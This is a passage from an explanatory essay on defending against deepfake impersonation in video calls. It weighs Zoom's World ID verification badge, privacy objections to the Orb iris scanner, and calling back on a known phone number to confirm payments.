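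Other services can supply a participant's verified name. Okta, which manages company logins, introduced a feature that shows a participant's verified company identity in end-to-end encrypted Zoom meetings (Okta, 2023). Zoom's *IDPartner* page describes an app that gives the host a name verified by the participant's bank. Both confirm who logged in, but not whether the face on the screen is real.

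### What a match supports

A successful check is good evidence that the enrolled person was at her phone and that a face in the call resembled hers at that moment. The call frame alone would prove little, because a deepfake of the director would also resemble her. Most of the protection comes from the selfie, because an impostor working only from public clips has neither her phone nor her live face.

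This would have seriously hindered the Hong Kong fraudsters, but only if the employee had insisted on it. They hosted the meeting, so they controlled whether to use the waiting room. He would have had to notice that the badges were missing or ask for a check.

A server could alter the director's mouth in frames after the check, or even in the frame that the app compares, and her face might still match. Face-recognition software is designed to return the same result when a person speaks, smiles or moves into different light, so a match contains almost no information about how the person's lips moved. This is why VeriLight needed a separate hash of the speaker's movements.

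World states that the integration "analyzes video only, not audio", so the badge stays on the director's tile even if a meeting server or a translator drops the "not" from her instruction.

*Zoom unveils AI governance tools for businesses users* (Sugue, 2026) lists a separate tool for detecting deepfake risks in video and audio among Zoom's October releases. A detector of synthetic speech might catch a cloned voice, but it is less likely to help with the missing "not", because a word can be deleted without adding any synthetic sound.

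The result also depends on the equipment that produces and displays it. Phone attestation is meant to reduce the risk that compromised software on the director's phone reports a false match. Zoom supplies the frame and shows the badge, so the clerk must trust Zoom's servers for both. World describes the frame as the one that other participants see, but the clerk's device may sharpen or redraw the picture after it arrives.

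### The claim of certainty

Some press coverage makes stronger claims than the companies do. The headline of Hale's *Zoom can now tell you for sure* (2026) claims certainty about whether the person you are speaking to is a deepfake, and UC Today writes of "definitive proof of liveness", while World claims only "high assurance". Even that claim is hard to assess because neither company appears to have published error rates for the three-way match or an independent security review of the Zoom integration.

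Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* describes a demonstration at the launch. The audience saw a deepfake of Alex Blania, the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, and then the real Blania passed the selfie check from a hospital bed. The demonstration shows that an honest user can pass under awkward conditions, but not how often the system would accept an impostor or reject a genuine employee.

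Even small error rates would matter in a large meeting. Suppose that each of the three possible comparisons between the pictures wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine participants, and that these errors are independent. About 3 per cent of genuine participants would then fail, and a meeting of 20 would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one failure. Skin smoothing or AI relighting could raise the rate by making the meeting frame look less like the Orb image. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and no published figure is available to replace it.

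### Objections to the Orb

Several authorities have acted against World's collection of biometric data. Torpey reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data collected in Kenya because the project had induced people to consent by giving them its cryptocurrency, WLD. The Philippine privacy regulator objected to the same incentives in October 2025. *The Orb's Eye*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, also objects on security grounds that iris patterns are permanent, so people can't replace them after a leak as they would a password.

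The Orb's makers reply that they never hold the pictures. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes their response that three outside organisations jointly process the encrypted iris codes and that none of them can read the underlying data. Sada also points to the project's open-source code. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a central store of photographs, but it doesn't settle whether people consent freely. World now offers to set up Orbs in its customers' offices, where employees may feel more pressure to agree from a manager than they would from an offer of cryptocurrency.

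World's answer for employees who haven't enrolled is to put Orbs in offices, which saves them a journey. This doesn't help someone who objects to the scan, or a supplier who joins from another company. World ID has less intrusive levels that rely on a selfie or a government document, but the Zoom check needs an Orb image. In Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*, Sada said 18 million people had scanned their irises, roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population. The Next Web (2026) notes continuing regulatory action in Spain, Germany, the Philippines and several other countries. A multinational may therefore be unable to enrol all its staff, in which case a strict waiting room would shut out honest colleagues.

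Matt Moynahan, chief executive of the rival firm GetReal Security, objects to relying on this one system. Biometric Update quotes him calling it "hardware-dependent, single-modality, point-in-time". World answers that its latest version no longer ties a World ID to one device or application, that organisations can replace compromised keys, and that session management can confirm the same person's presence throughout an interaction. Those features deal with lost phones and stolen keys, but verification still depends on World's own enrolment system, and a badge that lasts a day after one check shows only who was present at the time of that check.

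Torpey points out that two of the first firms to work with World on the Zoom product, Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, had bought WLD, either directly or through a crypto arm. Because they may profit from World's success, their participation is weak evidence that a disinterested buyer would choose the system.

### Calling back on a known number

A clerk can also confirm a payment through a second channel, without any biometric system. In its guidance on business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier, the FBI advises people to verify payment requests and any change of account number in person or by calling the person who supposedly made the request. In May 2025, when criminals were impersonating senior US officials in text and voice messages, the FBI advised recipients to find a phone number for the supposed sender independently and call it.

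When a clerk phones a director to confirm that the director is on a video call, the source of the phone number matters more than how the voice sounds. If the clerk dials the number listed in the company directory, an impostor on the video call has no obvious way to answer. A number from the meeting chat or invitation could reach the impostor instead. An incoming call is also weaker evidence than a call to the directory number, because callers can falsify the number that appears on the screen.

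The clerk should then confirm the recipient, the account, the amount and the date. World's check also uses a second device, but the director's phone confirms only her face and doesn't prompt her to approve the payment. The table compares the two methods, assuming the adversary doesn't control the phone call.

| What happens | World ID badge | Call to the director's known number |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor with no World ID poses as the director | No badge appears | She says she made no request |
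| A server removes "not" after she passes the check | The badge stays | She corrects the date when the clerk repeats it |
| The meeting's translator drops "nicht" | The badge stays | She corrects the instruction, if they share a language |
| The real director orders a dishonest payment | The badge stays | She confirms it |

The last row is a reason for companies to require a second person to approve large payments. Calling back also takes time, and it suits a single decision better than a whole meeting because nobody can confirm every sentence by telephone.

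The second channel helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose an adversary controls one video call in 100. If the adversary also controls the phone line in one in 100 of those calls, both channels are compromised in one call in 10,000. If the adversary controls the phone line in half of those calls, both are compromised in one call in 200, so the second check only halves the risk.

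Two channels that look separate may share a weak point. The phone call may run through an app on the same infected laptop as the meeting, or an intruder in the company's systems may have changed the number in the directory. A desk phone and a number saved on paper before the request arrived avoid both problems. The director needs a separate device too. If she and the clerk rely on a translation service, using the same one for both calls could give the clerk the same mistranslation twice.
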